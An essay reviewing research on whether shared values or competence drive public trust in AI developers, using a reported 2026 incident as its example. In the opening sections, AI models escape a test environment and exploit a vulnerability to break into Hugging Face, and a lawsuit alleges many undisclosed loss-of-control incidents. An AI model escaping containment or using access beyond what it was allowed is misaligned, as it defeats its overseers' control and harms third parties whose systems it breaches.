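# Shared Values or Competence: What Drives Public Trust in AI Developers

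## The question and the terms it needs

Public trust in AI developers is the willingness of people outside the industry to rely on the organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI). Few of them can inspect an AI model or check a company's safety tests, so most judge the people in charge instead. Risk researchers, who study how people perceive and live with hazards, had already seen this with nuclear power, genetically modified food and underground carbon dioxide storage. Since the 1990s they have disagreed about what people mainly judge. Some think it is whether those in charge share their values, and others think it is whether those in charge are good at the job. Both camps write about hazard managers, the organisations or people responsible for keeping a risky technology safe, such as operators, developers and regulators.

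In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, according to the German broadcaster DW. A newspaper reader with no technical training would not know how hard it is to contain such a system, but she could still ask what sort of organisation lets this happen. The break-in would be a competence failure if OpenAI's staff tried to contain the models but lacked the ability, and an integrity violation if they did not much care or hid what they knew.

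Further facts do not settle the matter for her. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could go on. Either an overstretched team or one that put results ahead of safety could have made that mistake. California sued OpenAI in November, and *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports both readings. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards and had misled the public. A company spokesperson answered that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge.

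### Why people judge the manager

Tang, Wei and Ren (2026), in *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, sort risks by who bears them and who controls them. A swimmer in open water chooses the risk, bears it and takes her own precautions. In what they call other-controlled risks, one party bears the danger and another has the means to limit it. Advanced AI is an other-controlled risk for nearly everyone. Members of the public have no say in whether OpenAI runs a dangerous test. They can at most decide how they feel about depending on the people who make that choice.

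It is not obvious why someone's opinion of the people responsible for a technology should affect their view of the technology itself. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) proposed that people need to rely on their trust in the authorities only when they don't understand a hazard well enough to assess its risks and benefits themselves. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated that work in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* and dispute this explanation. They tentatively suggest that people rely on powerful others when they lack personal control over a threat.

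The two explanations make different predictions about a software engineer who understands AI well but has no influence over the laboratories. If people rely on trust because they lack knowledge, her trust in AI companies should have little to do with how dangerous she thinks AI is, but if they rely on it because they lack control, her trust should have a good deal to do with her view of the danger. Most people lack both knowledge and control, so both explanations predict the same reliance on trust for them.

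### Trust, confidence and acceptance

Researchers have not used these terms consistently. Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked participants how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating each hazard, and called the answers social trust. Pauer and colleagues reused the question but called the answers competence-based trust. A reader who relies only on the labels could count answers to the same question as evidence for either side of the dispute.

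Social trust, in its stricter sense, is the willingness to rely on whoever manages a hazard because of the values and intentions one sees in them. A mother shows social trust if she lets her son use a chatbot because she believes the company would rather lose revenue than harm a child. An earlier, looser definition by Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) includes any willingness to rely on those responsible for managing technology, the environment or medicine, without specifying the reason. Their wording appears in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

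Social trust is supposed to come from salient value similarity, the judgement that a hazard manager shares the values one thinks matter in the case at hand. Which values are salient depends on the case. The same person may care most about privacy when the subject is a medical chatbot and about national strength when it is military AI, so she can find one company on her side in the first case and against her in the second. She does not need a complete picture of the company's outlook to make this judgement. If she thinks AI development is going too fast, hearing a chief executive call for a slower pace may be enough, though she may be wrong about what the chief executive really wants.

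Confidence is the expectation, based on past performance, that things will go as they should. A translator who has run contracts through the same AI model for two years without a serious error expects the next contract to go well too, and may never have thought about the developer's motives. In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) say that when people get advice about risk, their trust in the adviser's motives depends on how similar they think the adviser's values are to their own, and their trust in the adviser's competence depends on how good the earlier advice was. Earle and Siegrist combine value similarity and past performance in the *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*.

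Perceived competence is the judgement that a hazard manager has the skill and knowledge its task needs. It is close to confidence but not the same. A start-up that hires a dozen famous security engineers may look highly competent before it has any record. The translator may be confident without having any view of the developer's skill, since two uneventful years could equally be the result of easy contracts.

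An older distinction between trust and confidence comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, and *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) draws on it. Luhmann calls it trust when a person has considered the alternatives and confidence when she has not. A customer who has never thought about her bank's use of AI to screen payments has confidence in the bank. If news of a break-in makes her consider changing banks and she stays anyway, she now trusts it. On Luhmann's account, an incident can therefore turn confidence into trust without changing what the person does.

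Acceptance is the willingness to tolerate, support or use a technology, which is different from trusting those who run it. Tang and colleagues treat tolerance as a weaker stance, in which people put up with a risk they do not endorse. Studies of AI also need to specify what is being accepted. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses Koenig's distinction between using AI oneself, handing decisions over to it, and thinking its adoption good for society. A teacher may write her lesson plans with a chatbot, refuse to let it mark essays, and vote for a politician who wants to halt AI development, so whether she "accepts AI" depends on which of these a survey measures.

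An observer also can't infer trust from acceptance. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative, or when somebody else would punish a betrayal. A nurse whose hospital requires an AI tool uses it whatever she thinks of its maker. Conversely, people may trust an organisation's expertise and still object to the technology because, as Tang and colleagues note, they think it puts the burden on the wrong people.

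### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust between employees and managers in organisations, but technology researchers have used their framework widely. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Three perceived qualities of the other party contribute to this willingness. Ability is the set of skills that gives the party influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the party wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the party follows principles she finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

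The scheme seems to fit the dispute about values and competence. Ability corresponds to perceived competence. Benevolence and integrity belong with values because they concern what the party wants and the rules it keeps to.

Integrity does not fit, because its definition contains two tests. The party must keep to its principles, and the truster must approve of them. A company whose leaders announce that they will build the most powerful AI they can as fast as they can, and then do so, has been honest. But somebody who wants AI development to slow down would disapprove of its principles, so Mayer and colleagues would say it lacks integrity, as they do of a party that pursues profit at all costs. Most people would find it odd to say that a company lacks integrity because it did what it openly promised. It is clearer to use "integrity" for perceived honesty, openness and concern for the public,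 and "salient value similarity" for agreement about aims.

Under these definitions, a company may be honest but want things I oppose, or share my aims and lie to me. For example, a laboratory might campaign for the careful, gradual development I want while concealing its accidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Someone who believes this will think less of OpenAI's integrity even if she agrees with all of the company's stated aims for AI.

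Integrity and salient value similarity overlap when honesty is one of the values a person thinks matter, as it probably is for many people after an accident, when they want to know who knew what. A lie then lowers both, so the two are hard to tell apart in a survey.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate benevolence with a mentor who is fond of a protégé and helps without having to. No AI company has that kind of attachment to a particular newspaper reader. Its benevolence towards her can be little more than concern for the public in general, so this report treats benevolence as part of integrity. Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the truster has learned much about the other party's goodwill towards her. Most people never get beyond that stage with an AI company, so if the prediction holds outside the workplace, integrity should continue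 to matter a lot.

### Building AI and controlling it

Ability, in this scheme, is specific to a domain. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a technically gifted employee whom coworkers trust with analysis but would not send to an important customer. Two domains matter for AI developers. The first is building more capable systems. The second is controlling them, which means keeping a system within the limits its developers set, noticing when it leaves them, and stopping it.

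In many older technologies, the skill to make something work and the skill to keep it safe largely coincide. A pilot who flies well usually flies safely. An AI developer can have one skill without the other. In July, Boone reports, OpenAI's system found a previously unknown software vulnerability and used it to get into Hugging Face's servers. Readers of that news learn both that the company is very good at building capable systems and that it failed to contain one. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's own research, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

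Perceived skill at building AI may therefore raise fear, since a more capable system could do more damage, while perceived skill at controlling it should lower fear. A survey that asks only whether AI companies are "competent" lets each respondent decide which skill to think of. If half think of the engineers' technical skill and the other half think of the company's safety record, the two effects could cancel out, and a researcher might conclude that competence hardly matters to the public even though both kinds matter.

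### Four objects of trust

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in a system's competence, in technology companies, in government regulators or in scientific experts, and Flanders and Nungsari insist that these are not interchangeable.

AI systems are unusual objects of trust, because a system is all or part of the hazard and somebody else has to answer for its safety. Researchers nevertheless apply the language of trustworthiness to them. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), on AI assistance for people who claim public benefits, treats competence, integrity and benevolence as perceived properties of the software, on the premise that people attribute human-like qualities to it. Mayer and colleagues had restricted their definition of trust to parties that the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own, which excludes a spreadsheet but may include a chatbot for some users. Knowles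 and Richards, as summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), object to looking only at the machine. They see public trust in AI as a political relationship between institutions and publics, which no measure of a system's reliability captures.

The public may think well of AI researchers but suspect the motives of AI companies, because companies have owners, rivals and revenue targets. The two are easy to confuse because many researchers work for these companies. A researcher who resigns in protest over safety may even gain trust while her former employer loses it.

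Competence means something different for regulators, who need the power to inspect and enforce as well as technical knowledge. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in government by averaging three questions, two of which concern whether governments have the power to regulate AI development or to enforce such rules. A respondent who thinks her government is powerful could therefore score quite high on trust even if she finds its aims appalling.

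Trust in one object can also make up for distrust of another. The newspaper reader may think poorly of OpenAI and still tolerate its products if she believes a regulator would catch the company cheating. Flanders and Nungsari raise the possibility that some people welcome AI systems because they distrust the human institutions those systems might replace.

### Three questions

Siegrist (2021) argues in *Trust and Risk Perception* that researchers should ask which form of trust people rely on in a given situation, as well as whether trust is important at all. For AI, the first question is which judgement predicts trust. When somebody says she is willing to rely on an AI company, her answer may depend mostly on her view of its values or mostly on her view of its skill, and the balance could differ between companies, researchers and regulators.

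Which judgement predicts acceptance of a company's products is a separate question from which one drives trust in the company. People might trust a company for its values but still refuse its products if they doubt that anyone can control them. Others might use the products daily because they have always worked, even though they distrust the company.

Another question is which judgement matters when trust collapses. If the newspaper reader decides that OpenAI's staff were unable to contain their models, stronger containment would at least address her complaint. If she decides that they knew of the danger and kept quiet, stronger containment would address it only if she believed them when they announced it.

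## How judging that someone shares your values leads to trust

In the 1990s Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich, of Western Washington University, proposed that people who depend on a hazard manager decide whether to trust the manager by working out what the manager cares about and comparing it with what they care about themselves. If the two are close enough, they trust the manager. People can make this judgment without looking at any technical evidence.

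### From a situation to a judgement

Suppose an AI company offers a primary school a program that listens to children read aloud, and the school invites parents to a meeting. One mother worries about what will happen to the recordings of her daughter's voice, so privacy is salient for her. Cvetkovich and Winter define salient values broadly in *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*, as a person's ideas about which goals to pursue in responding to a problem and how to pursue them. These values include the person's understanding of the problem, the options and the probable result of each.

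The mother cannot observe the company's values, so she has to infer them, which Cvetkovich and Winter compare to mind reading. She combines her beliefs about a type of person, such as salespeople, with what the company's representative does, says or even looks like. If the representative mentions delaying the product for a year to keep children's recordings off the company's servers, she will probably conclude that they care about privacy. She might also consider an endorsement from a children's charity she supports, or news that the company had lobbied against a privacy law.

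She then compares the values she inferred with her own. If they are similar, she sees the representative as "one of us" and trusts him. Otherwise, she sees him as "one of them" and distrusts him. Cvetkovich and Winter add that people who think someone is hiding his motives tend to conclude that his values differ from theirs. So the representative could lose the mother's trust by dodging a question about who owns the recordings, even if the true answer is harmless.

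She has never asked how the program stores or encrypts anything. The company might care about privacy as much as she does and still be very bad at protecting it. Earle and Cvetkovich's theory is about how people come to trust, and that trust can be misplaced.

Researchers disagree about how much of this process is emotional. Cvetkovich and Winter regard trust as mainly a social emotion that arises quickly and is hard to explain. A National Science Foundation summary of a late-1990s project at Western Washington University describes the theory in terms of cultural narratives, which are stories in long-term memory that guide how people think and feel. It suggests that people may often be unaware of these stories' influence. The mother may have a story in which technology companies always end up selling your data, and interpret everything the representative says in light of it. Twyman and colleagues,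 by contrast, think that comparing someone's values with one's own may be purely cognitive, even though the values themselves involve feelings.

The disagreement affects how far we can rely on surveys. Cvetkovich and Winter point out that people are likely to switch to slower, deliberate reasoning when a researcher asks about their trust. People may then give reasons they thought of only after hearing the question, which is a problem for a field that depends heavily on questionnaires.

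### Why people would judge this way

The mother would need technical knowledge, access to the company's systems and several free evenings to assess the reading program properly, but she may need only a minute to decide whether to rely on the representative. Cvetkovich and Winter count this saving of time and effort among the main benefits of relying on others.

Similar values make it easier to predict how somebody intends to act, according to *Trust and the communication of flood risks* (Seebauer and Babcicky, 2017), which draws on earlier work by Earle and Siegrist. This gives the mother a reason to look at values rather than a confident voice or an expensive suit, which would be just as quick to assess. Sooner or later the company will face a choice that nobody discussed at the meeting, for instance when the police ask for a recording. If the people in charge value privacy as she does,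 they will probably choose as she would, which she couldn't predict just from knowing that they are excellent engineers.

Cvetkovich and Winter describe a study in which Earle asked people to think aloud about a statement on climate change. The more they trusted the person who made the statement, the fewer comments they made. This fits the idea that trust reduces how much people need to think, though they may simply have more to say when they disagree.

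Cvetkovich and Winter's surveys about American national forests give mixed support to the idea that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. People who rated their knowledge low depended more on trust when they judged the protection of endangered species, but the difference seemed weaker than the one Siegrist and Cvetkovich had reported for other hazards. For some wildfire measures, such as closing areas to visitors, trust predicted people's evaluations whether they rated their knowledge high or low. So people do not seem to use trust only to make up for what they don't know.

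### Why different publics trust different managers

Earle and Cvetkovich's theory makes it much less likely that a manager could win over the whole public. Earlier researchers had thought this possible in principle for a manager with enough objectivity, fairness and other qualities that everybody values, because they assumed trust rests on those qualities. A father at the same school meeting, whose son is falling behind in reading, may conclude from the year's delay that the company cares more about paperwork than about pupils, and he may prefer a rival that launched early. Both parents understood the representative correctly, so a better explanation of the delay would not necessarily bring them to agree.

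Cvetkovich and Winter held focus groups with Californians who had a strong interest in forest management. Some participants believed forests should be managed mainly for human use, thought the US Forest Service did not share this value, and distrusted it. Others put protecting species first, believed the Forest Service did too and acted accordingly, and trusted it.

The theory had not predicted a division that Cvetkovich and Winter found among people who thought the Forest Service shared their values but did not always act on them. Some blamed tight budgets or political pressure and tended to keep trusting the agency. Others held it responsible for giving in to such pressure and tended to distrust it, though less than people who thought its values differed from theirs. When an AI company calls for caution and then releases a model early, its sympathisers similarly have to decide whether to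 accept the excuse that its competitors would have done it anyway.

Cvetkovich and Winter used telephone surveys in Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico to test how well three judgements predicted how effective and acceptable people found the Forest Service's practices. For endangered species, value similarity was the strongest predictor, with a standardised weight of 0.43. People who were one standard deviation higher in perceived similarity rated the practices 0.43 standard deviations higher, if the other two judgements were equal. Perceived inconsistency between the agency's values and its actions had a weight of −0.27, and the belief that such inconsistency was justified had a weight of 0.16. The weights for wildfire were nearly the same. The analysis included no measure of competence, so it cannot show that values matter more than skill.

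Telling people that one shares their values may also build less trust than the theory suggests. In *Participation Builds Trust, Not Framing*, Goes, Thépaut and colleagues (2026) conclude from a national experiment on the energy transition that public participation, rather than the framing of messages, builds trust.

### The value similarity scale

Earle and Cvetkovich (1999) measured perceived similarity with six items, which Twyman and colleagues reproduce. Each item is a seven-point line between two opposite descriptions of the hazard manager, and the respondent marks a position on it. The table shows scores for an invented respondent, a retired nurse, rating an invented AI company. She thinks the company's leaders are thoughtful and want to help patients but are releasing medical AI much too fast. Because the similar end of each line is on the left, each score is 8 minus her mark, so a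 higher score means greater similarity.

| Item | Left end (1) | Right end (7) | Her mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | share my values | different values | 3 | 5 |
| Direction | in line with me | wrong direction | 6 | 2 |
| Goals | same goals as me | different goals | 5 | 3 |
| Views | supports my views | opposes my views | 4 | 4 |
| Action | acts as I would | acts against me | 6 | 2 |
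| Thought | thinks like me | thinks unlike me | 3 | 5 |

Her scores add up to 21, an average of 3.5, just below the midpoint of 4. According to the theory, she should lean slightly towards distrusting the company.

Such scores have predicted trust much better in some studies than in others. In two studies of an agency that managed nuclear waste, Earle and Cvetkovich found correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 between the scale and trust. Twyman and colleagues used the same scale for government agencies and consumer organisations that advised on risks from horse riding to heroin, and found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in trust that perceived similarity accounted for, which was about 45% in the nuclear waste studies but less than 10% in the later one. Twyman and colleagues suggest that the wider variety of hazards may explain the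 weaker correlations. People might also have clearer ideas about the values of a nuclear waste agency, which has one controversial job, than about those of consumer organisations in general.

### From trust to perceived risks and benefits

Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, extended the theory from the people who run a technology to the technology itself. They surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They tested a path model, a set of equations for how some variables are supposed to influence others. In their model, people trust those whose salient values are similar to their own, and this trust makes them see greater benefits and smaller risks in the technology. The model explained the students' perceptions of all three technologies very well.

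Trust may also explain why people who think a technology is dangerous usually think it isn't very useful, although plenty of things, such as strong medicines, are both. A student who trusts the nuclear industry may believe its claims about both safety and cheap electricity, while a student who distrusts it may believe neither. If so, the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit should be weaker among students with the same level of trust. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth found that it did weaken when they controlled for trust.

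Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose perceived risk and perceived benefit correlate at −0.50, and trust correlates at −0.60 with risk and at 0.60 with benefit. Multiplying the two correlations with trust gives −0.36, the part of the link that trust could produce by itself. The correlation that remains with trust held constant is

(−0.50 + 0.36) / √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = −0.14 / 0.64 ≈ −0.22.

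In this example, controlling for trust removes more than half of the association between risk and benefit, but not all of it.

The calculation works equally well if the students' liking for nuclear power came first and made them trust its operators. A survey at a single point in time cannot rule this out, however well the path model fits. Siegrist noted two decades later that most studies of trust and risk are surveys and provide limited information about causes. The sample is also narrow, because students at one university may judge companies and authorities differently from other people.

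Trust does not always make people feel safer. Seebauer and Babcicky surveyed 2,007 households in flood-prone Austrian municipalities. People who trusted their local government played down the risk of floods, but people who trusted emergency service volunteers saw a greater risk. Seebauer and Babcicky attribute the difference to what each group usually tells the public. If the same holds for AI, someone who trusts a researcher because they share values will become more worried about AI when that researcher warns of its dangers. The students in Zürich may have seen fewer risks because the people they trusted supported the technology.

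### Values, agreement or liking

The nurse's answers point to a problem with the scale. Her answers to the values and thought items show that she thinks the company more or less shares her values. Her average is below the midpoint only because she disagrees with what the company is doing.

The opposite can also happen. An illustrator might want the government to restrict image generators because they threaten her income, while a company lobbies for the same restriction because it would hurt a competitor. She knows the company's motive. She marks 1 for direction, views and action, and 6 for values, goals and thought. Her average score is 4.5, one point higher than the nurse's, even though the nurse thinks much better of the values of the company she rated.

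Three of the six items can therefore reflect agreement about an issue rather than shared values. If this agreement explains the correlation with trust, the studies have shown only that people trust those who agree with them. This matters because the nurse might forgive a company whose values she shares for a decision she dislikes, but the illustrator has no reason to keep supporting her company once it changes what it lobbies for.

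Cvetkovich and Winter's definition of salient values offers a partial defence, because it includes beliefs about the right means. Somebody who agrees with the nurse about how fast to release medical AI therefore shares one of her salient values in their sense. I see a drawback in this defence, because the more kinds of agreement count as shared values, the less surprising it is that shared values go with trust.

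Meijnders, Midden and colleagues (2009), in *The role of similarity cues in the development of trust in sources*, tested whether agreement on the issue alone explains trust. In an experiment with 261 people, readers placed more trust in a journalist writing about genetically modified food when his attitude to it matched theirs. Perceived similarity statistically mediated this effect. Agreement made the journalist seem more like the reader, and readers trusted a journalist who seemed like them. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, confirmatory bias, in which people rate a source as trustworthy because the source tells them what they already believe.

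Meijnders and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 172 people, in which the journalist expressed an attitude on a subject unrelated to genetically modified food. Agreeing with him on that subject could not confirm anyone's beliefs about genetically modified food, but it still raised trust in what he wrote about it, so the researchers preferred general similarity as the explanation.

Their result is good evidence against the view that only agreement on the issue at hand raises trust, and because it comes from an experiment, it avoids the survey studies' difficulty in establishing causes. It is weaker evidence that *salient* values are what count. If an opinion on an unrelated subject can raise trust, people may respond to similarity of almost any kind. A defender of Earle and Cvetkovich could reply that readers infer from the unrelated opinion that the journalist also shares the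 values that matter for food. Readers may also have trusted him simply because they liked him more. A journalist only reports on genetically modified food, so trusting him is less risky than trusting the company that makes it.

The scale measures more than agreement about a hazard. Twyman and colleagues gave participants advisers who shared or opposed their answers to general statements, such as one about whether people should be more moral. None of the statements concerned the risks on which the advisers gave advice. The similar advisers scored 5.54 on average and the dissimilar ones 3.29.

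Liking is harder to rule out. A customer who is fond of a company's chatbot may mark the left end of all six lines without thinking about values. Seebauer and Babcicky note that researchers often cannot separate trust, competence and past performance in people's answers. We would expect this if many respondents have one overall opinion of an organisation and base every answer on it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people's values directly instead of asking people how similar they think they are. Beilmann and Lilleoja's *Social Trust and Value Similarity* used the values reported by 51,308 people in 29 European countries to examine whether people were more trusting when they emphasised the values that prevailed in their country. The results suggest that similarity plays a part. However, they concern trust in society generally, and a person may trust her neighbours because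 they are like her without judging a power company the same way.

Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024), in *Are we on the same page*, studied institutions closer to hazard managers. They asked people about their own values and, separately, about the values they saw in three institutions of the Dutch energy sector, to see how trust and perceived similarity changed with each combination of the two. If only similarity mattered, people who care little about nature should see an institution that cares equally little as just as similar to them, and trust it just as much, as environmentalists do an institution that shares their strong concern. A gap between a person's values and an institution's should also have the same effect whether the institution cares more than the person or less.

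People trusted an institution more, and saw it as more similar to themselves, when both cared strongly about nature. The same was true when they thought the institution cared more about nature than they did, or was less selfish than they were. For example, someone who rates her own concern for nature at 3 out of 7 and the institution's at 6 would tend to report more similarity than someone with the reverse ratings, although the gap is three points in both cases.

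Ratings of similarity therefore seem to reflect a good deal of approval. Twyman and colleagues had suggested that people might compare a hazard manager with an ideal, such as an honest and altruistic adviser, as well as with themselves. A survey respondent who says an AI company shares her values may mean that its staff want what she wants, but may also mean they are as unselfish as she thinks people in their position should be.

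## How a record of performance leads to confidence, and how the two routes combine

People may rely on a company because it shares their values or simply because nothing has gone wrong so far. In the early 2000s, Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher combined these two reasons for relying on somebody in the trust, confidence and cooperation model. Other researchers have since applied it to subjects as different as self-driving cars and HIV prevention.

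### Two routes to cooperation

Suppose a telephone company wants to put a mast on the roof of a block of flats, and a tenant has to decide whether to object. In the model, she can reach a decision by two routes. One starts with information about the company's values, such as a letter explaining why it chose this roof, and leads to social trust if those values seem similar to her own. The other starts with information about performance. If the company already runs forty masts in the city and the neighbours have had no trouble with them, she becomes confident that this one will be no trouble either.

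Social trust and confidence both make the tenant more willing to cooperate. Twyman and colleagues use "cooperation" broadly, to include telling a researcher that one trusts the company, using its advice to form an opinion and acting on that advice. For the tenant, it would also include letting the mast go up. Because the two routes are separate, she might cooperate with a company she considers greedy if its forty masts have worked well.

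The full model also allows for differences between tenants, since some people are more willing than others to trust anyone. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for regulators, links this general trust to personality traits such as openness and optimism.

People have to interpret a record before it can give them confidence. The tenant may wonder whether the company deserves the credit for forty quiet masts or masts are just easy to run. Schafheitle, Weibel and colleagues studied this kind of question with invented descriptions of the European Commission. Readers' willingness to make a risky investment, which the researchers regarded as a consequence of trust, depended on how well the Commission seemed to perform, whether its results could be attributed to it, and whether it seemed to share the reader's values.

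The two routes combine because people's trust in a company's motives affects how they interpret its record. If one of the forty masts exceeded the legal limit for a week, a tenant who trusts the company's motives might blame a faulty part, while a neighbour who distrusts them might see carelessness. The tenant would remain more confident than the neighbour, even though both know the same facts. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher included this link because psychologists who study first impressions had found that information about people's morality tends to outweigh information about their performance.

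If the link exists, a reputation for good values helps a company in two ways. People cooperate more because they trust the company, and they judge its failures less harshly, so those failures reduce their confidence less.

### The first test, on electromagnetic fields

Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a trust and confidence model in the applied context*, tested the model on electromagnetic fields, such as those around power lines and mobile phone masts. They surveyed 1,313 Swiss residents by telephone in 2002 and used the answers to estimate the strength of each link in the model. Trust and confidence both affected cooperation, which included accepting such fields in one's own neighbourhood. The model explained the data very well after what the researchers called minor modifications. Adjusting a model to fit a set of answers improves its fit to those answers, so the good fit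 is weaker evidence for the model than it would have been without the changes.

According to Twyman and colleagues, two of the results did not match the model. The link between past performance and confidence was weak, and social trust directly affected confidence. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher suggested that their respondents knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge anybody's record in managing them and so based their confidence on trust instead.

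Earle and Siegrist tested this explanation in 2006 with a questionnaire about one familiar and one unfamiliar risk. For the familiar risk, past performance was more strongly linked to confidence, as they expected. For the unfamiliar risk, the weak link was instead between confidence and cooperation.

Twyman and colleagues rightly count this as an imprecise replication, but a weakness in either link has much the same practical effect. In a path model, the effect of a record on cooperation is the product of the two links' strengths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the links are 0.5 and 0.4 for a familiar risk. A record that is one standard deviation better then raises cooperation by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 standard deviations. That effect drops to 0.04 if the first link falls to 0.1, or to 0.05 if the second does instead. Whichever link is weak, a good record does little to win cooperation from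 people who don't know the hazard.

Trust affects cooperation both directly and through confidence. If trust raises cooperation by 0.3 directly and raises confidence by 0.5, and the effect of confidence on cooperation is 0.4, then the total effect of trust is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. Even if confidence had no effect on cooperation, the direct effect of 0.3 would remain.

In these surveys, as in the earlier ones, respondents may have based every answer on one overall opinion. Researchers have to vary values and a record of performance independently to find out whether each causes people to rely on somebody.

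### Two advisers with different records

Twyman and colleagues did so with 152 students at University College London, whose median age was 19. The students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as canoeing, mining and smoking. For each activity they saw one figure from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. Each source came with a photograph of a representative and a short text about the representative's values.

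The researchers generated both advisers' figures by adding random error to a reference value, which they presented as the actual risk. The error had a standard deviation of 5% for the better adviser and 20% for the worse one. For a reference value of 100 deaths per million, about two thirds of the better adviser's figures would fall between 95 and 105, and about two thirds of the worse adviser's between 80 and 120. Neither adviser tended to overstate or understate the risk. The government agency was the better adviser for half the students, and the consumer organisation for the other half.

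In the first 16 rounds, the students made an estimate and then saw the actual risk, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. With these error rates, we expect the more accurate adviser to be closer to the actual risk in 13 or 14 of those rounds. The students then judged 16 other activities without being shown the actual risks.

One adviser's text matched the student's answers to five general statements, such as "money matters more than most things", and the other's contradicted all of them. The better adviser shared the student's values for half the students, and the worse adviser did for the rest.

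Twyman and colleagues measured trust in two ways. For stated trust, students rated each source after the experiment, and the researchers divided the better adviser's average rating by the sum of the two averages. For revealed trust, they looked at how close the student's estimate was to each adviser's figure:

revealed trust = |estimate − worse adviser's figure| / (|estimate − worse adviser's figure| + |estimate − better adviser's figure|)

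Suppose the better adviser gives a figure of 12 deaths per million, the worse adviser gives 20, and the student estimates 14. Her estimate is 6 away from the worse adviser's figure and 2 away from the better adviser's, so her score is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. An estimate of 16, halfway between the two, would score 0.5, which means equal trust in both.

| Better adviser | Stated trust | Revealed trust |
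|---|---|---|
| Government agency | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Consumer organisation | 0.55 | 0.58 |

All four averages were significantly above 0.5, so students relied more on the adviser with the better record, but not nearly as much as they should have. If the better adviser says 12 and the other says 20, a score of 0.61 corresponds to an estimate of about 15.1, close to the midpoint of 16. Somebody who knew both error rates would give the better adviser about 94% of the weight, because the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, and would estimate about 12.5. The students made only modest use of a clear record with prompt feedback, which members of the public rarely get about a hazard manager.

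Students trusted the better adviser more when that adviser also shared their values, as shown by agreement with them on the five statements. The difference accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained. This effect is small, but it is surprising that there was any, since an adviser's opinion about money gives no information about the death rate among canoeists. Students also trusted advisers of their own sex and age group more. Twyman and colleagues had thought people might take these similarities as a sign of shared values, but they could not test this because every student also read about the advisers' values.

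The students favoured the better adviser more in their estimates than in their ratings. Twyman and colleagues suggest that people may rely on others partly by intuition and have limited insight into it, or that the ratings may be a poorer measure, because there were only five for each adviser and they depended on memory. The two scores may also be hard to compare. On a rating scale from 1 to 7, even a student who trusted one adviser completely and the other not at all would score only 7 / (7 + 1) ≈ 0.88, while revealed trust can reach 1. If the gap is real, questionnaires may underestimate how much a good record influences what people do.

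Twyman and colleagues provided the first behavioural evidence for the model, and it is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys. But the participants were students who lost nothing if an adviser was wrong. The advisers also only told them how dangerous the hazards were, and trusting someone to do that is quite different from trusting them to manage the hazards.

### Do people forgive those they trust?

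Twyman and colleagues found no interaction between an adviser's accuracy and shared values, and so no evidence that students excused errors by advisers whose motives they trusted. But their design could hardly have detected this, because the two advisers always had opposite values and the score only compares one adviser with the other.

To illustrate the problem with an invented example, suppose that people give an accurate adviser a stated trust score of 5 and an inaccurate one a score of 3, and that shared values add a point while opposed values subtract one.

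| Situation | Better adviser's rating | Worse adviser's rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better adviser shares the student's values | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Worse adviser shares them, errors not forgiven | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Worse adviser shares them, errors forgiven | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |

The two groups of students differ by 0.25 without forgiveness and by 0.31 with it. A researcher who saw only the scores would slightly overestimate how much values mattered and could not tell that some students had been lenient. The experiment therefore supports the two separate routes but provides little evidence about the link between them.

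In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, Hurst and Sintov (2022) randomly assigned more than 900 Americans to read one of eight messages about a self-driving car or its manufacturer. The messages described the car or company as skilled or unskilled, and as caring and open or neither, so the study could detect whether the effect of competence depended on integrity. Descriptions of high integrity raised support for policies that favour self-driving cars from 3.77 to 4.02 on a six-point scale, and descriptions of high competence also raised it. Each explained only about 1% of the differences in support.

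Hurst and Sintov predicted that competence would matter mainly when integrity was low, but they found that it helped about as much whether or not the message described the car or company as caring and open.

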